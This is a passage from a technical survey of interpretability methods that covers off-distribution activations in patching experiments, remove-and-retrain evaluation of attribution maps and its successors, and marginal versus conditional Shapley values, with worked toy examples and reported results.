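
where Q is the rotation, I leaves every coordinate unchanged, and D keeps only the coordinates to be swapped. Rotating the axes doesn't help if the natural activations form a disc, because a rotated disc is still a disc.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one cloud must move to form another when they are matched to make that average as small as possible. For all three methods, the distance was greater than a baseline computed between natural activations. Plots along the activations' two main directions of variation also showed the altered points spreading away from the natural ones.

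The researchers chose layer 10 for their mean-difference plot because it had the smallest distance of any layer, but they note that a small distance did not always mean the clouds looked alike. They also stress that a greater distance does not mean an experiment reached the wrong conclusion.

Some interventions keep activations much closer to their original values. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how language models arrive at the confidence they state in their answers. It tests steering (adding a chosen direction to an activation), patching and noising in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. After each intervention, the cosine similarity between the altered and original activations was above 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Their lengths differed by at most about 10%.

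A cosine above 0.99 doesn't rule out an unusual activation, because activations from different trials at the same position had cosines of 0.997 or more in 95% of pairs. A better argument in the same paper is that interventions moved activations by similar amounts at several token positions but affected the model's confidence at only one of them. If any disturbance of that size were enough to change the model's confidence, the effect should have appeared at the other positions too.

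### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an altered activation divergent if it falls outside the natural range, and they distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. One harmless case is a change that does not affect the next layer's output. Suppose that layer computes only h1 − h2 and 2·h1 − 2·h2. Adding 1 to both activations may create a pair that never occurs in the data, but neither result changes. Such changes lie in the layer's null space, the set of directions that its weights map to zero. Similarly, if the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, changing one negative number to another has no effect.

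Divergence can also be harmless when the network uses an activation only to make a coarse distinction. Suppose b is about 1 when a is low and about 3 when a is high, and the next layer depends only on whether b is positive. Patching b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a new combination of a and b, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

Pernicious divergence switches on a hidden pathway, which is a route through the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In the two-input example, the term 3·max(0, h1 − h2) is a hidden pathway. The paper gives an example in which such a pathway produces exactly the result that a researcher hopes to see. The activation has four coordinates, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

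- Unit 1: max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- Unit 2: max(0, b − 0.5)
- Unit 3: max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is positive. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching takes the average activation for class A minus the average for class B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the class B activations to turn them into class A activations.

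| Activation | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

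Both patches change the network's answer to class A. The first works only through unit 3, which is zero on every natural activation, while the second works through unit 1, which also responds to natural members of class A. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both as successes and conclude that the added vector carries the signal the network itself uses for class A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between natural ones. For the first case, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where unit 3 is silent and the total is zero, so the patch no longer changes the answer. They take this to confirm that the original success was spurious. But the new point is also the average of the two natural class A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as class A. An average of natural activations can therefore be unnatural itself, which is a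 problem for both this remedy and mean ablation.

A hidden pathway can also leave the answer unchanged in one context and alter it in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the example with a third answer, class C. With natural activations, C wins only when the context value exceeds 1.25. After the first patch, unit 3 adds to C's score, and C wins from 0.75. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss this change. Experimenters can't check every possible context, so seeing no effect doesn't prove that a divergence is harmless.

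Whether a divergence matters also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In slides for the paper, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" computational pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it. The first patch in the table supports the claim that some route from this layer can produce the answer "class A", but not that the network normally uses that route.

### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

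To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues adapt a training loss from Grant's earlier work. Distributed alignment search normally adjusts its rotation using only the network's output. The added loss also compares the patched activation with natural ones.

Suppose a patch is meant to produce an activation that represents a high price and a low limit. The researchers find natural activations from inputs with a high price and a low limit and average them to get a target, h_CL. The loss is

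L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL),

which falls as the patched activation ĥ gets closer to the target in position and direction. They multiply L_CL by a weight ε and add it to the usual loss. On a Llama-based model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the accuracy of the interventions, meaning how often the output changed as the proposed procedure predicted.

They also tried a version that applies only to the coordinates the search identified as relevant, and tested it on an artificial layer with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. Training with the output alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions, compared with 0.007 for the new loss alone. Intervention accuracy was above 99% in both cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

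The researchers also tested whether the rotations worked on classes they had not been trained on. They split the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced group, found a rotation on one group and tested it on the other. The new loss gave higher accuracy on this test. Over 30 training runs, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation. But the runs used three combinations of losses, so some of that relationship may reflect other differences between the losses.

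The method has two weaknesses. Its target is an average, and the table above shows that a network can treat an average differently from each of the activations that went into it. The method also reduces all divergence along the chosen directions without identifying which part is dangerous. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) restates it. A small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway.

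### Seeing a strange image and measuring a strange activation

Anyone can see that a photograph covered in black squares is unusual, and may guess why a classifier would call it a crossword. A doctor would notice a pregnant man in a table of patients. But an activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it whether ordinary data could have produced it. Researchers have to measure how unusual it is, and the result depends on which measure they use.

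The software library *reward-lens* builds in such a check, based on Grant and colleagues' work. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the coordinates vary together. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

which measures the distance from the mean relative to the natural spread in each direction. The library flags any activation with D above 2. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch had less than a tenth of the effect under study, and pernicious otherwise.

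The labels only roughly match the distinction they are based on. Patching a component that controls the output will have a large effect, so a slightly unusual activation could be enough for the component to be labeled "pernicious". A dormant change would be classed as harmless because its effect hasn't appeared yet. The threshold is also hard to interpret for large components. If a component's activations follow a bell curve in 100 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a D of about 10, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all natural activations.

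The check can also miss combinations of values that never occur in the data, like the one described at the start of this section. In the two-input example, h2 is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Setting it to zero gives D = 1, which is below the threshold. Zero is an ordinary value for h2, and a check that examines one component at a time ignores h1. Treating the pair as a single component would expose (1, 0), because h1 and h2 are always equal in the data.

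As another check, Grant and colleagues suggest reporting any unit that is silent on natural data but becomes active after an intervention. This would catch the unit max(0, h1 − h2) in the two-input example. The check is harder to apply to the many language models that use smooth functions in place of max(0, x), since their units have no clear boundary between silent and active.

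## Does retraining after removal solve the problem?

If a network gives odd outputs on altered inputs because it wasn't trained on them, an obvious response is to retrain it on altered inputs. Leave-one-covariate-out does this for tables by deleting a column and fitting a new model. In 2018 a team at Google Brain applied the idea to photographs to compare attribution methods, which score how much each pixel matters to a network's output.

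### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called their test ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". (This is Sara Hooker. Giles Hooker wrote the permutation studies.) It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original photographs.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test photograph by importance.
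3. In each photograph, replace a chosen fraction of the pixels, starting with the highest ranked, with the average colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design, from fresh random weights, on the altered training photographs.
5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test photographs.

A lower accuracy earns the attribution method a better grade, because a good ranking should have removed the pixels that a network needs.

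Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on the datasets ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs), Food-101 (75,750 pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 pictures of birds). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, trained five networks for each setting and averaged the results. Two control rankings did not depend on the network. One was random, and the other used a Sobel filter to rank pixels by how sharp an edge they lay on.

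The random ranking showed how much difference retraining makes. The networks classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, their accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, so a lack of information can't explain why accuracy fell so far without retraining.

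The attribution methods did badly. These are the ImageNet results when the top 90% of pixels were removed:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

The last three are basic methods that produce one map per photograph. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. These three methods did worse than random in almost every setting on all three datasets. The exception was guided backpropagation, which did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad averages 15 maps, each computed after adding different noise to the photograph. It did worse than a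 single map when applied to gradients or integrated gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random.

ROAR became a standard test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts it among the more defensible ones because it controls for the change in distribution, though the compute needed for retraining has kept most applications small.

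### What the retrained network measures

ROAR takes only the pixel ranking from the original network. The accuracy comes from a newly trained network, so it measures how well a network can learn the labels from the remaining pixels. The original network may have used different information from the new one.

In the two-input example, suppose a researcher removes x2 and trains a new network on x1 alone. The new network can learn 2·x1, which is correct on both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so x2 looks unimportant. But the original network uses x2, which supplies half of the output at (1, 1). Removing x1 instead and retraining makes x1 look unimportant too.

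Retraining eliminates the misleading output of 4 at (1, 0), but only by replacing the network that produced it. Retraining would give the same result for f, the plain sum x1 + x2, and the network 2·x1, even though 2·x1 ignores x2. In the framework of Covert and colleagues, this method is removal by separately trained models.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the ranking. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. Their remedy for the second possibility is to remove larger and larger fractions of the pixels and look for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy of the information disappears. In the two-input example, removing both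 inputs would reveal that the pair matters, but not whether the original network used x1, x2 or both.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data, and the result shows the difference between the two questions better than they intended. Each example has 16 columns,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label is whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four places, so only the first four columns depend on z. The random quantity η enters every column through the vector d, and ε is noise. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the columns in the worst possible order, with the 12 that don't depend on z first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

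But the original model did use those 12 columns. They reveal η, which lets a linear model subtract it from the first four columns and estimate z more accurately. The least-squares solution gives the 12 columns nonzero weights, except in the unlikely case that a and d are exactly perpendicular. The retrained model could do without them because it learned to cancel η using the first four columns alone. ROAR therefore correctly identified which columns contain information about the label, but not which columns the original model used.

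Some decisions depend on the data rather than on a particular model. A hospital that wants to know whether it can stop paying for a blood test should retrain its model without the test result, because it would have to retrain the model anyway if it dropped the test. But a patient who wants to know why the existing model raised an alarm needs an answer about that model. ROAR also grades a method over a whole dataset, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of tests for explanations, points out that retraining doesn't directly assess the explanation of any single prediction.

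### The outline of the missing pixels

ROAR can also mismeasure the information left in the data. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method picks out the object's pixels, and ROAR replaces them with a flat colour. The retrained network can learn that a flat patch on the left means "left", so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good method a poor score.

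They separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered picture. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, and a bar means "given". Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is the information the picture gives about the class once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third term could cancel the second, but it is zero whenever the mask can be worked out from the picture, which is easy when the removed pixels are filled with a flat colour.

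Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a network on masks alone, without pixel values. The masks came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

To fix this, they make the missing pixels hard to spot. They assume each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonals. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages depend on one another, so a program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise to keep a network from recognising exact averages.

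Rong and colleagues found that the new filling made evaluations of attribution methods much more consistent. They removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. With a flat colour and retraining, the two orders' rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, the flat colour put integrated gradients with SmoothGrad last among four variants of integrated gradients, and the new filling put it first. So the flat colour may partly explain SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR.

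Retraining also stopped making much difference. The correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33. They called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

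ROAD skips retraining, so it tests the network that the researcher wanted to explain. It relies instead on the filled-in images being ordinary enough for that network to handle. ROAD's results agree with those from retraining, which is some evidence that the images are ordinary enough, although both tests could share a fault.

Some current work also changes the input more carefully and leaves the network unchanged. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) study six networks that flag unusual events in surveillance video. They mask part of a description of each scene, then use a generative model to rebuild the video's features. Masking the events' outcomes changed every network's score far more than masking the same number of random items. Both altered the features by about the same amount, which helps rule out the size of the alteration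 as the explanation.

### A preference for blurry maps

Another fault of ROAR is that blurring an attribution map can improve its result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found that their detailed maps did slightly worse on ROAR than the maps from two methods that produce smooth ones. They suspected that smoothness explained the difference, and when they blurred their own maps, they matched the other two methods.

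Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, studied the effect systematically. They began with two ways of removing pixels that involve no network at all: scattering the missing pixels at random, and removing a single rectangle in a random place. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share of picture removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
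|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can learn to fill in scattered gaps, but a large rectangle can hide the whole bird. The rectangle therefore scores much better under ROAR than scattered pixels do, although neither "explanation" contains any information about what a network uses. This undermines the argument that a fall in accuracy probably means the removed pixels mattered to the original network. It may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

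Song and colleagues support the point with the data processing inequality, a theorem which holds that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let A be an attribution map, X the picture, and Z the network and attribution method that produced the map. Let Ã be the map after a fixed operation, such as blurring, that uses only the map. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Blurring therefore can't add information about the network to a map, so if blurring improves the map's ROAR grade, a better grade doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map.

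In one constructed example, the ROAR score improves even though the attribution map loses all its information about a variable Z. A picture has two pixels, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is X1. Depending on Z, the map ranks X1 first half the time and X2 first the other half. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixel by setting it to zero. When it removes X2, X1 still reveals the label, and the best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time overall. Suppose every map is then replaced with the same one, which always ranks X1 first. The map no longer depends on Z, but ROAR now always removes X1, and accuracy falls to the 50% expected from guessing, which ROAR counts as an improvement.

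Real maps showed the same tendency. Song and colleagues blurred nine kinds of map, two of them controls that ignore the network, on three datasets and at three removal levels. This made 81 comparisons for each combination of test and smoothing method:

| Test | Grade improved by Gaussian blur | Grade improved by max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

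Max-pooling replaces each value with the largest one nearby. The counts give only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. Even without added blur, the smoothness of a method's masks accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. ROAD's filling makes the outline of the missing region harder to see, but it doesn't remove the advantage of hiding one solid region.

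The theorem doesn't prove that the blurred maps were worse explanations, because blurring a noisy map could make it more accurate without adding information. Similarly, the average of several noisy thermometer readings is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading, though averaging adds no information. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against ROAR, because it contained no information about a network that averaging could bring out.

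*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) also argues that an unrealistic assumption in the test caused most of the poor results that Hooker and colleagues reported. ROAR's finding that integrated gradients are no better than a random ranking is therefore weak evidence against the method.

### Training one network to accept missing parts

ROAR trains a new network for every attribution method and every removal level. A researcher can instead train a single network on inputs with random parts missing and use it for all removals. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) takes this approach with language models that classify text.

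They first reject the usual reason for worrying about off-distribution inputs. If removing a word from a trained network's input lowers the network's confidence, the removal caused the drop, because nothing else changed. A network trained on such inputs might have given a different output, but it would have been a different network.

Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data. For inputs unlike the training data, the network had nothing to learn from, so its output depends heavily on its random initial weights and on choices such as its design. They call explanations that rely on such outputs "socially misaligned". They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A researcher removes the word by replacing it with a special mask token, so every explanation compares the model's output for the word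 with its output for the mask. But the mask never appeared in the sentiment data, so those data can't have taught the model what to output for it.

In the two-input example, setting x2 to zero at (1, 1) gives x2 a score of −2 if training happened to produce f, 1 if it produced the plain sum, and 0 if it produced 2·x1. The same thing happened in Hooker and Mentch's experiment, where 100 networks disagreed most about rows unlike the training data.

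Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, in which they add a copy of every text to the training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. It also nearly erased the differences between ways of removing a token, which were large in ordinary models. In those models, the best results came from using a mask token or blocking attention to the missing position.

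The training also made it harder to explain a prediction by finding a few input words that preserve the model's confidence. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a random search through small sets of words could find sets that kept an ordinary model's confidence as high as the full text did. In the specially trained models, the best sets from the same search left confidence about 15 points lower than the full text did. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the ordinary models' behaviour on strange inputs, where a few words can more easily push confidence to an extreme.

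Unlike ROAR, this method tests the same network that makes the predictions, and it can explain a single prediction. But someone has to adopt it before the network goes into use, because applying it to a finished network produces a new one. Suppose we continue training f on copies of its data in which one input is set to zero and the target is unchanged. The network must now output 2 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), as 2·max(x1, x2) does. Removing either input at (1, 1) then changes nothing. This is true of the new network, which needs only one of the inputs, but not of f. Hase and colleagues add that their training reduces the influence of the initial weights but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

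Models already trained with a mask token can be retrained with very little loss of performance. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar procedure to RoBERTa, which was pretrained to predict masked words. RoBERTa's performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and masked inputs were no longer off-distribution according to a statistical test.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original network and fine-tunes a copy for testing. The copy trains on inputs with up to a fraction β of their parts removed at random. Because this removal doesn't depend on any attribution method, the copy can't learn to infer the class from the outline of the missing parts, and the same copy can test every method. The test removes a random selection of the parts that a method ranks highest, but never more than a fraction β of the whole input, which is the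 most the copy was trained on. If β is 10% and a method marks 40% of a picture as important, the test removes at most a quarter of the marked pixels at a time.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took maps from established methods and replaced growing shares of them with noise, so they knew the right order in advance. The table shows how well three tests that remove the most important pixels recovered that order for Grad-CAM maps. A value of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal.

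| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the CIFAR-100 maps in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest leakage through the mask as one cause. On two text tasks, however, removal without retraining recovered the correct order almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend this simpler test wherever a model performs well with parts missing.

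The experiment assumes that the undamaged maps were good and that noise always makes them worse. The copy starts from the original network's weights, but fine-tuning changes it and may make it depend on parts that the original did not use. The objection to ROAR still applies, though less strongly, because the copy has less opportunity to change than a network trained from scratch.

### Retraining after removing a component

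Researchers can also retrain after removing part of the network itself, as Zeiler and Fergus did with whole layers. Such experiments show whether a design needs a layer to learn a task. They can't show what the layer did in the original network, because the remaining layers may have learned to do the same thing during retraining.

Fine-tuning after a removal shows other neurons taking over from the deleted ones. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) studies small language models that label names of people, places and organisations. It deletes the neurons most important for this task, which makes performance collapse, and then trains the damaged model further. In DistilBERT, most of the recovery came within two epochs (passes through the training data), and after eight epochs performance matched or exceeded its original level. The deleted concepts had moved to remaining neurons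 in earlier layers.

The collapse in performance before retraining shows that the original model depended on the deleted neurons, or at least that it couldn't work with them missing. The recovery after retraining shows that the model could learn to work without them, which is what an engineer needs to know before shrinking a network. A researcher who saw only the performance after retraining would conclude that the neurons had been unimportant.

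Circuit researchers ask how a particular set of weights performs a task, so they usually keep the weights fixed. If Wang and colleagues had retrained GPT-2 small with only their 26 heads intact, good performance would have shown that 26 heads can learn to choose between two names, but not that those heads were already doing so. Other sets of heads might have learned the task equally well. In the two-input example, a network retrained with h2 fixed at zero would learn to output 2·h1, and nobody could tell from its perfect accuracy that the original network had added h1 and h2. Retraining a large language model for each of thousands of ablations would also take far too much computation.

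Retraining is the right procedure when the removed part acts only through training. For example, measuring the influence of a training photograph requires training a network without it, as in the ProxySPEX experiment on training images. A neuron or a pixel acts while the network is running, so it can be removed without retraining. Keeping the weights fixed preserves the network under study, but that network has not been trained on the altered state, so the result depends heavily on the replacement value.

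## What should replace the part that was removed?

A researcher who keeps the weights fixed has to decide what to put in the gap. The two traditions have tried similar values, usually under different names:

| For inputs | For components | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Zero ablation | Same arithmetic, different meaning |
| Average values | Mean ablation | Closely |
| Marginal sampling | Resample ablation | Closely, except in what the researcher averages |
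| Conditional sampling or generated content | Counterfactual patching | Loosely |

The effect of replacing a part with zero depends on what zero represents in the network. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, zero represented an average pixel, so replacing pixels with zeros was the same as replacing them with average values. In a transformer, setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant amount the head adds to the residual stream on every prompt.

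Marginal sampling and resample ablation both take the replacement value from another input chosen at random. KernelSHAP uses the average output over many draws, whereas circuit researchers usually compare each output with the original and average the losses. In the two-input example at (1, 1), where the original output is 2, resampling h2 gives outputs of 4 and 2 with equal chance. The average output, 3, has a squared error of 1, but the average of the two separate squared errors, 4 and 0, is 2.

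Conditional sampling and counterfactual patching both keep the replacement close to its surroundings. In conditional sampling, a generative model filling the hole where a Pomeranian's face was will probably draw another dog's face, because that fits the rest of the picture. A researcher doing counterfactual patching would instead choose something that changes the network's answer, such as a cat's face.

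### Marginal or conditional values for inputs

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined removal by conditional averaging. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so their software used marginal averaging as an approximation. Other researchers then looked for better approximations. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that this effort was misguided because removal should have been defined by marginal averaging instead of conditional averaging.

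They separate a person's real features from the numbers that someone feeds into the model. In the world, a person's age and income are related. But typing a new age into a form doesn't change the number in the income box. To find the effect of some inputs on the output, we should therefore fix those inputs and let the others vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes,

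E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].

The right side is marginal averaging. The argument doesn't require knowing how age and income affect each other, because it concerns only the calculation inside the computer.

Their simplest example is a model that returns x1 and ignores x2, on the same data as the two-input example. Conditional averaging gives x2 half of the credit, as it does for the network 2·x1, while marginal averaging gives it none.

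Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, turn the same objection into an axiom they call Dummy: a feature that the model doesn't use must score zero. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of each patient. The model used only three of the ten, but conditional averaging gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that such scores could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was required to ignore.

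Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical problem with estimating conditional averages from matching rows of data. Suppose a patient's blood measurements are so precise that no other patient in the data shares any of them. Then any one measurement is enough to identify the patient. Whichever feature comes first in the Shapley procedure gets all the credit, so after averaging over all orders every feature gets the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Matching patients approximately avoids it, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. The problem comes from this way of estimating conditional averages, not from conditional averaging itself. Still, Sundararajan and Najmi don't recommend marginal averaging. They prefer to replace missing features with a fixed baseline, because the axioms then allow only one set of scores for a given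 model and baseline.

People argue for conditional averaging because marginal averaging creates strange inputs. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. Someone could hide a biased model in the same way, because other columns reveal a person's sex.

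So both sides appeal to fairness. Changing only the entry for sex on a form would not change the second network's answer, and marginal averaging correctly gives sex no credit. But the network would still treat men and women almost exactly as the first one did, and conditional averaging reflects this by giving sex some credit. It would do so whether the network used those other columns as a substitute for sex or for some legitimate reason, so it can't distinguish between the two.

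Frye and colleagues' best example doesn't depend on what "using" a feature means. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. The other 1% are outliers, in which the first five features follow the opposite number. A model called an isolation forest learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. Each outlier is unusual because its first five features disagree with the rest, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. Marginal averaging got this wrong for about a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional averaging made far fewer mistakes. Marginal averaging fails here because it combines features from different points, and many of those combinations are outliers themselves.

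### Explaining a loan and finding a gene

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Hugh Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither set of values is best for every purpose, and supports this with two experiments on linear models. (A different Chen co-wrote *Every Component Is a Lookup*.)

In one example, a model predicts whether loan applicants will default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores than with conditional ones. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know which features the bank's model uses, because changing a feature it ignores won't change the prediction.

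In the other case, the aim is to learn about leukaemia, and the model is only a tool. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the others, so the gene it keeps may not be the one that affects the response. Conditional scores spread credit over the whole group, and ranking genes by those scores recovered more of the 40.

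The loan experiment is less informative than it looks. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is

φ_i = β_i(x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is the feature's weight and μ_i its average. Setting the feature to its average changes the model's score by exactly this amount, so marginal scores were bound to win. Janzing and colleagues' own experiments have the same weakness. They measure errors against this formula, which is the marginal score by definition.

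In the gene experiment, marginal scores also recovered more of the true genes when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A biologist may therefore do better to change the model than the replacement value.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the researcher lists. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received some of the credit and the other features' scores fell, even though the model did not use body mass index.

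Several proposals try to combine the two approaches. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the researcher's knowledge of causes in the world. If two features are correlated because of a common cause, its scores equal the marginal ones. If one feature causes the other, fixing the cause changes the values of the effect, but not the other way round. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so that impossible inputs contribute nothing. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) sets features directly, as marginal averaging does, but averages only over inputs that resemble real data.

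In the two-input example, the proposals that rely on probability or resemblance both ignore the misleading output of 4 at (1, 0). But like conditional averaging, they then can't distinguish f from the network 2·x1, which doesn't use x2.

Researchers haven't settled whether to use conditional or marginal scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial and computes both, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside.

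### Zeros, averages and random activations inside a network

Circuit researchers have mostly argued about how much damage a replacement does for reasons unrelated to the component's job. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, tested zeros and means by using each to shrink GPT-2 small. Their program works like ACDC but removes whole heads and MLPs instead of connections. A component replaced by zeros can be deleted, while one replaced by its mean becomes a constant that the program adds to the residual stream.

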